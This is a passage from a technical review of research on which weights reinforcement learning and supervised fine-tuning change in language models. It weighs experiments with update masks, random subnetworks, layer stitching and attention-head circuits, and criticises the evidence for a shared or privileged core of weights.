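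Part of the difference arises because SGD changes so few weights. In Qwen3-8B, 0.01% of the weights changed by more than the tolerance, which is about 1,700 entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Since a matrix's rank can't exceed its number of non-zero entries, those entries alone could give at most 41% of full rank. But the number of changed weights can't explain the whole difference, because the share of changed weights varied from 0.01% to 0.16% across the SGD runs while the effective rank hardly changed.

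Even the SGD updates have many directions. If the figures are percentages, an effective rank of 26% means more than 1,000 directions in a matrix of that size. In the DAPO model of Cai and colleagues, the rank-1 component could nearly replace the full update once enlarged, but it had only 3.7% of the update's squared length. A small shared space could therefore contain the part of an RLVR update that improves the answers, but probably not most of the update.

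### Training inside a small space

Kaushik and colleagues also trained new models by keeping the shared directions fixed and training only their coefficients. For RoBERTa-base, a small language model, they took the directions from adapters for other tasks, and the resulting models averaged 84.0 on six language tests, compared with 83.7 for ordinary LoRA. For a Vision Transformer, training 10,000 coefficients gave 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image classification test, compared with 92.8% for training all 86 million weights. The gap was larger on a test of flower species, where training the coefficients gave 90.1% and training all the weights gave 98.8%.

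Fine-tuning can work well in a small subspace even when the subspace is chosen at random. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan and colleagues trained RoBERTa in random subspaces to measure each task's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of trainable values that reaches a chosen level of performance, usually 90% of that of full fine-tuning. About 200 values were enough for a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. A random subspace contains nothing learned from other tasks, so good results in a small subspace don't show that tasks share its directions. A fair test would compare the supposedly shared directions with the same number of random ones.

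Kaushik and colleagues combined eight image classifiers and kept 83.5% of their separate accuracy on average, compared with 68.0% for the best of six merging methods. But their combined model stores separate coefficients for each task and applies the matching set in each test, while the other methods produce one set of weights for all eight tasks. The result therefore shows that the adapters compress well when stored together, but not that one set of weights can serve all eight tasks.

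## Whether the overlapping weights are needed

The weights that a reinforcement learning run changes are enough to reproduce what the run learned, but they probably aren't the only weights that could learn it. In small models, training a random 1% of the weights has worked about as well as training all of them, which is evidence against the idea that every run must change the same core weights. The commonly changed weights may still be easier to train than others, but nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle this.

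### Sufficient, necessary and privileged weights

A set of weights is sufficient if the model can learn the skill by training only that set. It is necessary if the model cannot learn the skill while that set is frozen. It is privileged if training it works better than training other sets of the same size, for instance by reaching the same score in fewer steps.

Suppose a model has ten weights, and training any three of them is sufficient for it to learn a skill. No set of three is necessary, because training three of the other seven would also work. If training weights 1, 2 and 3 teaches the skill in half as many steps as training any other three, those weights are privileged but still not necessary.

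Resetting weights in a finished model doesn't show whether training needed to change them, because the model can depend on changes that another run could have done without. The reinforcement learning experiments below test that need by freezing weights during training.

### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that training only the weights that a full run changed gives nearly the same model as the full run, in both test scores and weight values. To test this, they completed a full run, recorded its update mask $m$, and went back to the base model. They then trained again with the same data, settings and number of updates, but multiplied the gradient by the mask at every step:

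$$m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, so weights outside the mask have a gradient of zero and never move.

| Method | Weights equal to the full run | Score, full run | Score, mask only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 94.0% | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| PRIME | 90.5% | 69.8 | 72.2 |

The DPO score is an average over five tests, and the PRIME score is for MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. The mask-only model did at least as well as the full one on every test. The weight comparison uses the usual tolerance of $10^{-5}$; at $10^{-4}$, all the weights matched.

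Much of this agreement follows from how the mask was built. The mask excludes weights that the full run left at or near their base values, and the second run froze those weights at their base values. DPO training left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the released Tulu 8B model. If the full DPO run here was similar, the unchanged weights had to match, and the second run reproduced about two-thirds of the weights it could train.

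The perfect match at $10^{-4}$ is also weaker evidence than it seems. At the learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a weight needs about 200 full steps in the same direction to move that far. Most weights in the full run probably never did, so the base model itself might match the full run almost perfectly at this tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report that comparison.

We should expect the two runs to stay close because, in mixed-precision training, the model computes its answers from the bf16 weights. If a weight's bf16 value never changes, the answers are the same whether training froze the weight or moved its master copy by less than half a gap. Freezing such weights therefore barely changes the answers or the gradients of the other weights. The main exception is weights that change during training and later return to their starting values, which made up about 8% of the model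 in the PRIME run with saved checkpoints.

The higher scores are weak evidence that freezing helps. A gap of 2.4 points on MATH500 is 12 problems, and there is only one pair of runs for each method. If the two models are nearly identical, such a gap is more likely to be noise than an improvement. But the DPO training loss was consistently lower with the mask, which is harder to dismiss as noise in the tests.

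The experiment shows that the changed weights are enough to repeat the same run. But the mask came from the same data and settings, so the result doesn't show that one run's mask would work for another. Mukherjee and colleagues also didn't train a random set of weights of the same size, so the result can't show that the changed weights work better than a random set would.

### Masks chosen from the base model

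Zhu and colleagues chose their masks before any training, using only the base model's weights. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model behind the five public RLVR models, and compared full training with masks of principal weights, non-principal weights, low-magnitude weights, and the last two combined. They also trained a random mask that contained the same share of each layer as the combined mask. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

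| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.44 | 58.59 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.82 | 55.44 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.40 | 56.90 |
| Low-magnitude | 58.6% | 56.69 | 57.77 |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74.0% | 56.24 | 58.37 |
| Random | 74.0% | 55.34 | 56.89 |

Zhu and colleagues also tracked how far the model's token probabilities drifted from the base model's. This drift followed that of the full run most closely with the combined mask and was slowest with the principal mask. They conclude that they can use their theory to identify, without any training run, the weights that reinforcement learning can use.

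The principal mask scored lowest after both 320 and 500 steps, but some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The combined mask includes every low-magnitude weight, yet it scored 0.45 points lower than the low-magnitude mask after 320 steps. After 500 steps, it beat the random mask by 1.5 points, but nearly all of that difference comes from AIME24, a test with only 30 problems, on which the combined mask scored 40.3% and the random mask 34.7%. On the other three tests, the two masks scored within 0.4 points of each other.

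The runs with different masks also seem to have used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, which puts some masks at a disadvantage. A run that trains half the weights changes the model less at each step than a run that trains all of them. The principal mask is at a further disadvantage because principal weights tend to be large, and larger weights need larger changes to register in bf16. A weight of 0.05 must move by about 0.00012 before its bf16 value changes, which takes about 120 full steps in one direction. The principal mask may therefore have learned slowly because rounding hid its changes, rather than because reinforcement learning can't use those weights.

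The scores fit this explanation, since every mask was still improving. The principal mask gained 1.6 points between steps 320 and 500, while the full run gained 1.2. Training the principal mask again at several higher learning rates would show whether it can match the full run.

Another of their experiments suggests that higher learning rates could make training unstable. They compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts its trainable matrices from the principal directions (the largest patterns) in the base weights, at three learning rates on two base models for 200 steps each. PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA, and it often collapsed early at the higher rates. The principal directions therefore seem to be more fragile under reinforcement learning, but this may not apply to the principal mask, which trains individual positions in a matrix rather than directions. At the rates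 where PiSSA stayed stable, it did not clearly differ from LoRA, which suggests that runs can also learn from that starting point.

### Random masks

The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis takes its name from the lottery ticket hypothesis of Frankle and Carbin, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole network when trained alone. Researchers usually find these "winning tickets" by training the network and then removing weights. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that RLVR doesn't need such a search, because a pretrained model contains so many winning tickets that a random choice will usually find one.

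The researchers selected a random 1% of each weight tensor before training and froze the rest. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and two 0.5-billion-parameter versions, one on school mathematics and the other on sorting names alphabetically. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the sorting task, they tried 20 different random selections, called masks. Nearly all the masks matched or beat full training, although any two overlapped only about as much as expected by chance, with a Jaccard index of about 0.005.

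They then reduced the number of trainable weights, using five masks at each size. Masks with 0.05% of the weights still matched or nearly matched full training. Performance dropped sharply at about 0.01%.

#### Learning rates

The smaller masks needed much higher learning rates. These are the rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the last column multiplies the rate by the number of trained weights:

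| Share of weights trained | Number of weights | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 billion | 0.000001 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 15 million | 0.0001 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 million | 0.001 | 1,500 |
| 0.05% | 770,000 | 0.001 | 770 |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | 0.004 | 600 |
| 0.001% | 15,000 | 0.01 | 150 |

Adam can explain why the product stays nearly constant at first. If each step moves every trained weight by about the learning rate $\alpha$ against its gradient $g_i$, the loss falls by about

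$$\alpha \sum_{i \in S} |g_i| = \alpha\,|S|\,\bar g$$

where $S$ is the set of trained weights, $|S|$ is their number, and $\bar g$ is their average gradient size. A random mask has about the same average gradient as the whole model, so a mask with 1% of the weights needs a learning rate 100 times higher to make the same progress at each step.

This also suggests that the smallest masks, at 0.01%, may do worse because their weights can't safely move far enough, regardless of how many dimensions the task requires. A learning rate of 0.004 can already move a typical weight of 0.010 to 0.018 by more than a fifth in one step. A higher rate might keep the product at 1,500, but it would probably damage the model. Adewuyi and colleagues instead take the drop at 0.01% as a sign that RLVR needs a minimum number of trainable dimensions.

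#### The Fisher argument

Adewuyi and colleagues explain their results with the Fisher information matrix $F$, the measure of curvature used in the three-gate theory. Its eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are directions in the space of weights, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ show how strongly the model's output probabilities respond along each one. The argument assumes that training steps are small and that a few directions account for nearly all of the response:

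$$\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)\,(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d)$$

where $r$ is much smaller than the number of weights $d$, and $\epsilon$ is close to zero. It also assumes that each important direction is spread over many weights, so that no entry of $v_i$ exceeds $\mu/\sqrt d$ for some constant $\mu$.

If both assumptions hold, an update affects behaviour mainly through its movement along the $r$ important directions. Every large enough random set of weights contains part of each direction, so training only that set can produce nearly the same change in behaviour as training the whole model.

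A case with one important direction shows how this works. Suppose every entry of $v$ is $1/\sqrt d$ and a full update has to move a distance $t$ along it. Each weight then moves by $t/\sqrt d$. If only $k$ weights can move, each must move by

$$\frac{t\sqrt d}{k}$$

to travel the same distance along $v$. That is $d/k$ times as far as before, or 100 times as far for a mask of 1%, which matches the higher learning rate. The update as a whole becomes ten times as long, and most of it lies outside the important direction. The argument works only if the model hardly responds to that extra movement.

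The evidence for a small $r$ is weak. Adewuyi and colleagues saved one gradient at each of 150 steps while the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to sort names, and found an effective rank of about 44. But 150 gradients can't span more than 150 directions, however many the model has. The gradients were also of the training loss at different points in the run, while the Fisher matrix describes the model's response at a single point. Adewuyi and colleagues also make an assumption about how widely the important directions are spread over the weights, which they call plausible and hard to verify, but they don't measure the spread.

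The proof also wrongly treats the largest of the remaining eigenvalues as no greater than their average, when it must be at least their average. The proof then assumes that the smallest eigenvalue isn't extremely small, which is hard to reconcile with a matrix in which a few directions account for nearly everything.

The theory also does not predict where performance drops. If 44 directions were enough, a few hundred or a few thousand weights might be enough, depending on constants the theory does not specify. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, performance dropped at about 49,000 weights. The general idea could still be right, and the link between mask size and learning rate fits it well, but the evidence that random masks work is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

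#### What the random masks rule out

Each mask left 99% of the weights frozen, and the 20 masks together cover only about 18% of the model. So a run doesn't need to change any particular weight, or all the weights in any large set. If every run had to change a particular 10% of the model, nearly all of these runs should have failed.

But a random mask of 1% also includes about 1% of any core. If the core held 20% of the model, each mask would train core weights amounting to 0.2% of the model. Since masks of 0.05% were still enough, the core weights in each 1% mask could in principle have been enough on their own. Ruling this out would require freezing the whole core and training a random selection of the remaining weights.

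The results are also compatible with a privileged core. Adewuyi and colleagues write that the near-zero overlap "rules out the existence of a single privileged subnetwork", but they didn't compare random masks with masks of the weights that full runs change. In their experiments, one random mask did better than training only the first or last layer, so the location of the trainable weights can matter, even if many choices are good enough.

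Some weights could also have an advantage only at ordinary learning rates. At $10^{-6}$, small weights have an advantage because a smaller change is enough to alter their bf16 values. At $10^{-4}$, a single full step can change the bf16 value of a weight of 0.03, so most of that advantage disappears. Full runs could therefore keep changing the same small weights even if other weights would work equally well at a higher learning rate.

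#### How far the results extend

The runs lasted only 100 or 150 steps, while the public NV-ProRL model trained for more than 3,000. A random 1% of the weights may be enough for what a model learns in its first 100 steps but not for what it learns later. Some of that early learning may only be how to present an answer. The full runs may also have had more left to learn than the masked ones, because 100 steps of full training at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ can move a weight by only about 0.0001.

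The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were fairly easy. Adewuyi and colleagues expect larger models to have even more redundancy, but say harder tasks with longer interactions might need more trainable weights. The masked runs collapsed more often than full training, especially with very small masks. The researchers also suspect that random masks cause more forgetting of earlier skills because the masks can include principal weights, but they haven't tested this.

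The claim that any random choice of weights will work is therefore well supported only for small models and short runs. A few successful runs on a larger model would be enough to extend the evidence against a necessary core of weights, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the learning rate might be the cause.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Research on supervised fine-tuning reached a similar position earlier, partly by a different method. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked which part of a finished update carries a skill. They used grafting, which copies the fine-tuned values of selected weights into the base model:

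$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta^0 + M \odot \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the full update and $M$ is a mask with entries of 0 or 1. An optimisation procedure searches for a small mask that keeps the model's performance high. Applying the update only to the selected weights, about 0.01% of the model, kept more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance with no further training.

Grafting therefore shows that a very small part of an update can be enough in a finished model. Other parts could also be enough, because the search stops at one good mask. Testing whether the model depends on the selected weights would require resetting them and keeping the rest of the update. When one model had learned several tasks together, the masks for different tasks barely overlapped, though the overlap was larger for similar tasks. This is some evidence against one core shared by all supervised tasks, but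 the masks all came from the same training run.

In 2024, Xu and Zhang trained random masks with supervised fine-tuning. According to Adewuyi and colleagues, masks with 0.001% of the weights matched full fine-tuning on language understanding tasks, again with higher learning rates. Xu and Zhang explain that the loss is flatter for small masks, so larger steps are safe. This result makes it less likely that random masks succeed because of something specific to reinforcement learning, such as its limit on how far the model's behaviour moves at each step.

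Adewuyi and colleagues cite earlier work on image networks in which random masks failed and researchers had to prune carefully to find good subnetworks. Random masks may work better in a pretrained language model because it already has most of the abilities that the fine-tuning task requires.

More recent work has applied masks to supervised updates in a more structured way. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula as grafting but gives each row and each column of a weight matrix its own gate. An entry of the update stays only if both its row and its column are switched on:

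$$M_{ij} = r_i\,c_j$$

Such a mask is easier to interpret than a scattered set of weights because it selects whole activation channels. But it can't isolate the individual positions that separate runs share, so it isn't suited to testing whether those positions are needed.

### Training one run with another run's mask

The most direct test of a privileged core would be to train run B using run A's update mask, with the same base model but a different seed or dataset. If runs share weights that are especially easy to train, B should train better with A's mask than with a random one.

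The comparison needs two kinds of random mask. One would contain the same number of weights from each matrix as A's mask, chosen uniformly at random. The other would also match the sizes of the base weights, using the same bands as the size-matched baseline for overlap. Without the second kind, A's mask could do better than the random one just because it contains more small weights.

| Result in run B | What it would suggest |
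|---|---|
| A's mask beats both kinds of random mask | The runs share privileged weights, and size doesn't explain why |
| A's mask beats uniform masks but only equals size-matched ones | The advantage comes from weight size |
| All the masks do equally well | No sign of privileged weights at this mask size |

The masks would have to be small. Full runs often change between 10% and 60% of the weights, and if a random 1% is already enough, masks that large would probably all succeed. It would be better to use the 0.05% or 0.01% of weights that moved furthest in run A, measured from float32 copies. Random masks begin to fail at those sizes, so an advantage for A's mask would be visible.

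Each mask would also need its own search for the best learning rate. At a single rate, a mask of small weights could score higher just because rounding removes fewer of its changes. The scores should be recorded throughout training, because a privileged set might reach the same final score as the others, only sooner. Several masks and seeds per condition would show whether a difference of one or two points is more than noise.

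The same setup could be used to test whether the overlapping weights are needed, by freezing all the weights that several earlier runs changed in common and training a random selection of the others. If run B still learned the skill with a suitable learning rate, none of the overlapping weights would be necessary.

Published experiments cover parts of this test. Mukherjee and colleagues reused a mask only in a repeat of the run that produced it. They suggest reusing masks across runs and algorithms but don't try it. Zhu and colleagues compared their combined mask with a random one, but they took the combined mask from the base model, not from an earlier run. They also matched the random mask on the share of each layer but not on weight size. Adewuyi and colleagues trained many random masks but none taken from a full run. The complete test wouldn't require much more computation than they used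 to train 20 masks of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps each.

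## Whether the common weights form identifiable components

Even if no particular weights are necessary, the weights that runs change in common could lie in a recognisable part of the network, such as a few attention heads. We found no study that ties these weights to a circuit or other component with a known function. Changes spread almost evenly over layers and matrices, and nobody has explained the patterns inside the matrices. Some studies find parts of a network that affect a specific behaviour, but they don't check whether the commonly changed weights lie there.

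### What would count as a component

A component here is a layer, head, neuron or direction that researchers can name and study on its own. To show that the common weights form a component, researchers would need evidence that these weights are concentrated in it and that the same component stands out in other runs. They would also need to show that undoing the changes in that component affects behaviour more than undoing similar changes elsewhere.

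Concentration is easy to measure. If a unit $u$ has $n_u$ weights, of which $c_u$ changed in every run, and the whole model has $n$ weights, of which $c$ did, then

$$E_u = \frac{c_u/n_u}{c/n}$$

A value of 1 means no concentration. Values slightly above 1 mean little, because the units are so large that even tiny differences are statistically significant. One head's slice of the query projection in a 7-billion-parameter model has about 524,000 weights. If each weight had a 37% chance of changing, the share that changed would typically vary by less than 0.1 percentage points. A share of 38% would therefore be far outside chance, but it would not show that the head holds a skill. Comparing heads with each other, after allowing for the sizes of their weights, is more useful.

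Many studies set the unit's output to zero, which is called ablation, instead of resetting its weights to their base values. Ablation also removes whatever the unit did before fine-tuning. If zeroing a head lowers a model's test score by 30 points but resetting its weights lowers it by only 1, then the head matters for the test, but the changes fine-tuning made to it have little effect on the score.

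### Layers and matrices

Mukherjee and colleagues examined a DPO model and a PRIME model layer by layer and found that changes were spread almost evenly, with only the layer normalisation weights nearly untouched. Wu and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter RLVR and SFT models. In the RLVR models, the middle layers all changed by similar amounts, while the token embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and the output head (the matrix that scores every possible next token) changed less. SFT also left the embeddings and normalisation weights almost unchanged but changed the output head considerably.

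Rounding could explain why layer normalisation weights hardly change. They start at 1 before pretraining and usually stay much larger than the weights in the big matrices. In bf16, a weight of 0.5 must rise by about 0.002 before its stored value changes, which is 64 times as far as a weight of 0.01 must move. At the learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ that Mukherjee and colleagues used in two of their runs, a rise of 0.002 takes about 3,900 full steps in the same direction. The normalisation weights could therefore have moved as far as any others without changing in the saved file.

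An even spread across layers also doesn't rule out concentration within a layer. Suppose a layer has 12 heads, and training changes 80% of the query weights in one head and 40% in each of the others. The average for the layer is 43%, so the unusual head would hardly show.

Mukherjee and colleagues infer from the even spread that all layers must change to reproduce the behaviour of a fully fine-tuned model. The spread is weak evidence for this, because Adam moves nearly every weight by a similar amount whether or not the change is useful.

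In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO and SFT on the same mathematics problems, measuring how far weights moved rather than how many changed. They started both runs from the same OLMo-2 model, kept the batch sizes equal and most other settings the same, and saved 20 checkpoints from each. Both methods changed the query and key weights most. SFT made much larger changes than GRPO, especially in the middle layers, where it also affected the MLPs more.

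Because earlier research had linked middle layers to the storage of facts, Rajani and colleagues suspected that these changes explained why SFT lowered scores on tests of knowledge. To check, they froze parts of the model during training. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, improved, but scores on other tests fell, and they call the results inconclusive.

Their finding about query and key weights doesn't identify a component either. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, these projections hold more than a billion weights, spread across every head in every layer. Large changes in them would fit the idea that fine-tuning mainly alters which tokens the heads attend to, but wouldn't show which heads matter.

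The finding may also be specific to OLMo-2, which, unlike the Qwen2.5 models, normalises its queries and keys before comparing them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Zhu and colleagues examined, the chance baselines for the 13th block imply that an average run changed about 58% to 60% of the query and key weights, compared with 61% to 64% of the value and MLP weights. These percentages measure how many weights changed, so they don't directly contradict a result about distance.

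### Bands and attention channels

The pattern is clearer inside the attention matrices, where Zhu and colleagues' consensus maps have bands, which are rows in the query, key and value projections and columns in the output projection.

To interpret them, it helps to write out what a row and a column do:

$$q_c = \sum_j W^Q_{cj}\,x_j, \qquad y_i = \sum_c W^O_{ic}\,z_c$$

Here $x$ is a token's vector as it enters the attention part, and $q_c$ is one number in a head's query. The heads produce the numbers $z_c$ by averaging the value vectors, and $y$ is the attention part's output vector. Row $c$ of the query projection therefore computes one number, called a channel, for one head. Column $c$ of the output projection adds one channel of a head's result, $z_c$, to every number in $y$, with a different weight for each.

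The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 12 heads per layer, each with 128 channels. Rows 1 to 128 of the query projection belong to the first head and rows 129 to 256 to the second, so row 300 is the 44th channel of the third head.

The row bands and column bands therefore both correspond to channels inside heads. The other dimension of each matrix, where the query and output projections showed no clear pattern, corresponds to the token's vector. Zhu and colleagues also marked the boundaries between heads in their plots of one run. The share of changed weights varied within heads as well as between them, so differences between heads don't fully explain the pattern.

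#### Whether a channel is a meaningful unit

A single value channel may not be a natural unit. The rotation experiment by Zhu and colleagues mixed all the value channels in each head without changing the layer's output, so the stored channels are only one of many sets that can perform the same computation. A band in the value projection could depend on this arbitrary choice of channels, because Adam and rounding both act on the stored numbers.

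Query and key channels are less arbitrary because Qwen models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of them, each at a different speed. If the bands followed these speeds, they would appear at the same channels in every head, and researchers could describe them as changes to how the model uses position. One could check this in the public models, but we found no such analysis.

Bands can also become denser or sparser without any change in what the layer computes. Halving all the weights in a value row and doubling the weights in the output columns that use it leaves the layer's output the same. But smaller changes now register in the value row, and only larger ones register in the output columns. After the same training steps, the value band would look denser and the output bands sparser.

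Zhu and colleagues also map two models trained as agents, one to plan and one to search the web. The stripes of changed weights lie mostly outside the stripes of principal weights. This fits an explanation based on weight size, because principal weights tend to be large and rounding alone would produce some of the separation.

#### Testing what a band does

Zhu and colleagues don't test what the channels in the bands do, and we found no other study that links a band to a function.

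A basic test would need only the public models. In one trained model, one could reset the rows that most runs changed heavily to their base values and measure the loss of accuracy, then compare it with the loss from resetting other rows of the same matrices whose updates were equally large. If both resets reduced accuracy equally, the commonly changed rows would have no special importance for the trained skill. If resetting the commonly changed rows reduced accuracy more, it would be worth studying which inputs activate their channels.

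### Swapping layers between two models

The best evidence on where behaviour changes comes from *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), a study of code generation. It trained several models with reinforcement learning from one SFT checkpoint and varied how strictly it tested their programs. The lenient reward required a program to pass only the tests with short inputs, while the strict reward required it to pass every test, including those that slow programs fail.

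On hard problems, models trained with lenient tests wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while models trained with strict tests wrote more that gave wrong answers or crashed. Both solved nearly the same share of problems. The difference in failures also appeared with other random seeds.

Zheng and colleagues then compared the weights of a lenient and a strict model, each with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. Nearly every layer held close to an equal share (1.56%) of the squared difference, and only the first two held much less. The difference wasn't low-rank within layers, because the ten largest patterns in each layer explained only 10% to 19% of that layer's squared difference.

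To find out which of these differences affected behaviour, they built hybrid models with some layers from one model and the rest from the other, a method called layer stitching. They tried several points at which to switch from one model to the other, and also swapped two blocks in the middle. They measured how much of the difference in timeouts each set of layers carried:

| Layers, numbered from 0 | Share of all layers | Share of the difference in timeouts |
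|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 25% | almost none |
| 16 to 47 | 50% | all of it |
| 24 to 31 (part of the row above) | 12.5% | about half |
| 48 to 63 | 25% | almost none |

The hybrids solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the hard problems, so the swaps didn't break the models. The outer half of the layers holds nearly half of the squared weight difference but has almost no effect on this behaviour. Layers 24 to 31 hold about an eighth of the weight difference but account for half of the effect. The size of the weight changes therefore doesn't show which layers matter most for this behaviour.

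The effect probably comes from something specific that training changed in the middle layers, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to replace timeouts with wrong answers while leaving the solve rate nearly unchanged. A control with random changes of the same size would help to confirm that these layers aren't simply more sensitive to any change.

#### Why this doesn't locate a shared core

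Layer stitching locates what two runs do differently. The difference between their weights is

$$\theta^A - \theta^B = (\theta^0 + \delta^A) - (\theta^0 + \delta^B) = \delta^A - \delta^B$$

so any change that both runs made in the same way cancels out. If both models learned to solve harder problems through the same changes in the outer layers, every hybrid would contain those changes and the experiment wouldn't detect them. To look for shared learning, one could replace blocks of each trained model with the corresponding blocks from the SFT checkpoint. If the same block caused the largest loss in several models, beyond the loss from blocks with equally large updates, that would be evidence of a common component.

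The block that stands out spans eight of the 64 layers and contains roughly four billion weights, so even a perfectly repeatable result would leave a lot of searching to do. The experiment also covers only one pair of models and one behaviour, and other behaviours could depend on other layers.

Zheng and colleagues also used the whole weight difference as a direction:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{lenient}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}$$

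Values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 mix the two models, values above 1 extrapolate beyond the strict model, and values below 0 extrapolate beyond the lenient one. As $\alpha$ increased from −0.5 to 1.5, timeouts fell and wrong answers rose, while the solve rate stayed nearly flat. On the 141 problems that both the $\alpha = 2$ model and the strict model solved, the $\alpha = 2$ model's correct programs ran about 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's.

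This direction is identifiable in one sense, because it has a clear, adjustable effect and the same approach worked in three coding settings and at two model sizes. But it spans nearly every layer, and because it is a difference between two runs, it leaves out whatever they have in common.

### Attention heads in circuits

Attention heads are a more promising unit than whole layers because researchers can sometimes describe what a head does. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared the circuits of several fine-tuned models with those of their base models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SFT and with GRPO on the same mathematics dataset, then ran GRPO a second time on GSM8K. They extracted a circuit every 100 steps.

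#### How they found the heads

Their method represents the network as a graph in which heads and MLP blocks pass signals to later parts. To score a connection from part $u$ to part $v$, they run the model on a clean text and a corrupted text and estimate how much the prediction depends on the signal between the two parts:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}$$

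Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted texts, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction moves. The method averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two sets of activations. The highest-scoring connections form the circuit. Park and colleagues call a head emergent if it is in the fine-tuned model's circuit but not the base model's.

The choice of texts makes this comparison hard to interpret. For the base model, the clean text is the start of an answer in its own style, and the corrupted text is the start of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". For the reasoning models, the two texts swap roles. A head could count as emergent only because the clean text is different, even if training never changed the head. Running the base model on both arrangements of the texts would show how many heads appear for this reason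 alone. The emergent heads may also reflect a style of opening more than mathematical ability.

#### SFT and GRPO

SFT added many heads to the circuit, mostly in the middle and later layers. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained at the end of training. GRPO added fewer heads, and their number rose and fell with the accuracy reward. The final GRPO set was small and overlapped little with the SFT heads. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods develop different specialised heads.

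"Limited overlap" is hard to assess without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. The model has 336 heads (28 layers of 12). Two random sets of ten would share 0.3 heads on average, and two or more only about 3% of the time, so even two common heads could be notable. The two GRPO runs are the more relevant comparison for a shared core, since they differ mainly in their data. Park and colleagues list the emergent heads, so one could count how many recur in both runs and compare that number with chance.

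Circuit membership also seems less stable than the positions of changed weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the same rows remained the most heavily changed during a run, while in the GRPO runs by Park and colleagues, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit. Part of this movement may come from the cutoff, since a tiny change in score can move a head across it if the head scores close to it. A head can also join a circuit because its inputs from earlier layers changed, so a list of emergent heads can include heads whose own weights did not change.

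SFT and GRPO differed less in a second base model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. GRPO added many more heads after 500 steps, spread over the early and middle layers, so the result looked more like SFT. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama is weaker at mathematics, but they describe the link as a correlation.

#### Turning heads off

Park and colleagues also tested whether the emergent heads matter. In two distilled models, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, they set the output of about five to ten heads to zero. They compared the emergent heads with heads found only in the base model's circuit, and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. These are the average scores on four tests, two of them editions of the AIME:

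| Heads set to zero | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 50.1 |
| Emergent reasoning heads | 29.8 | 53.5 |
| Heads only in the base model's circuit | 29.6 | 54.3 |
| Heads in the TriviaQA circuit | 0.0 | 53.5 |

Removing the emergent heads has no distinctive effect. In the smaller model, it lowers the average score about as much as removing the base model's heads and far less than removing the TriviaQA heads. In the larger model, removing any of the three groups raises the average. Some of this is probably noise, since each AIME has 30 problems and one problem is worth 3.3 points.

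In the SFT runs, zeroing about ten emergent heads lowered every score sharply, often to near zero. But the TriviaQA result shows that removing a few heads can disable a small model completely, even if those heads have no special connection to reasoning. Resetting the heads to their base weights would be a better test of what SFT added.

Results from strengthening and weakening heads are also mixed. Park and colleagues took the heads that emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K and scaled their output in the base model. Multiplying the output by 1.3 raised the MATH score from 56 to 60, but halving it raised the score even more, to 63. Halving also cut the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four problems to one. The heads affect the model's answers, but these results don't show that GRPO improved the model's mathematics by strengthening them.

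#### Neurons and circuit shortcuts

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* reports above-chance overlap in neurons. This is some evidence that the same neurons recur, though the overlap could reflect a general tendency of the base model rather than a common skill.

By contrast, Wu and colleagues write that independent RLVR models reinforce "different orthogonal circuit shortcuts for the same task". But they don't trace any circuits, and the claim doesn't follow from the low cosine similarities between the models' updates, because orthogonal updates can change the same attention heads.

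### Connecting the mask to a component

The masks and the circuit results come from separate studies, but the public models would allow a direct comparison. In the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, each head has 196,608 weights of its own in the query projection and the same number in the output projection. Groups of six heads share their key and value weights, so leaving those out at first would be simplest.

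For each of the 336 heads, one could count the positions that several independent runs all changed and divide by the number expected from the sizes of the base weights. The count should exclude models that may descend from one another, such as DeepScaleR and DeepCoder. The heads with the highest ratios in one set of runs should also have high ratios in a separate set; otherwise, there would be no recurring unit to test.

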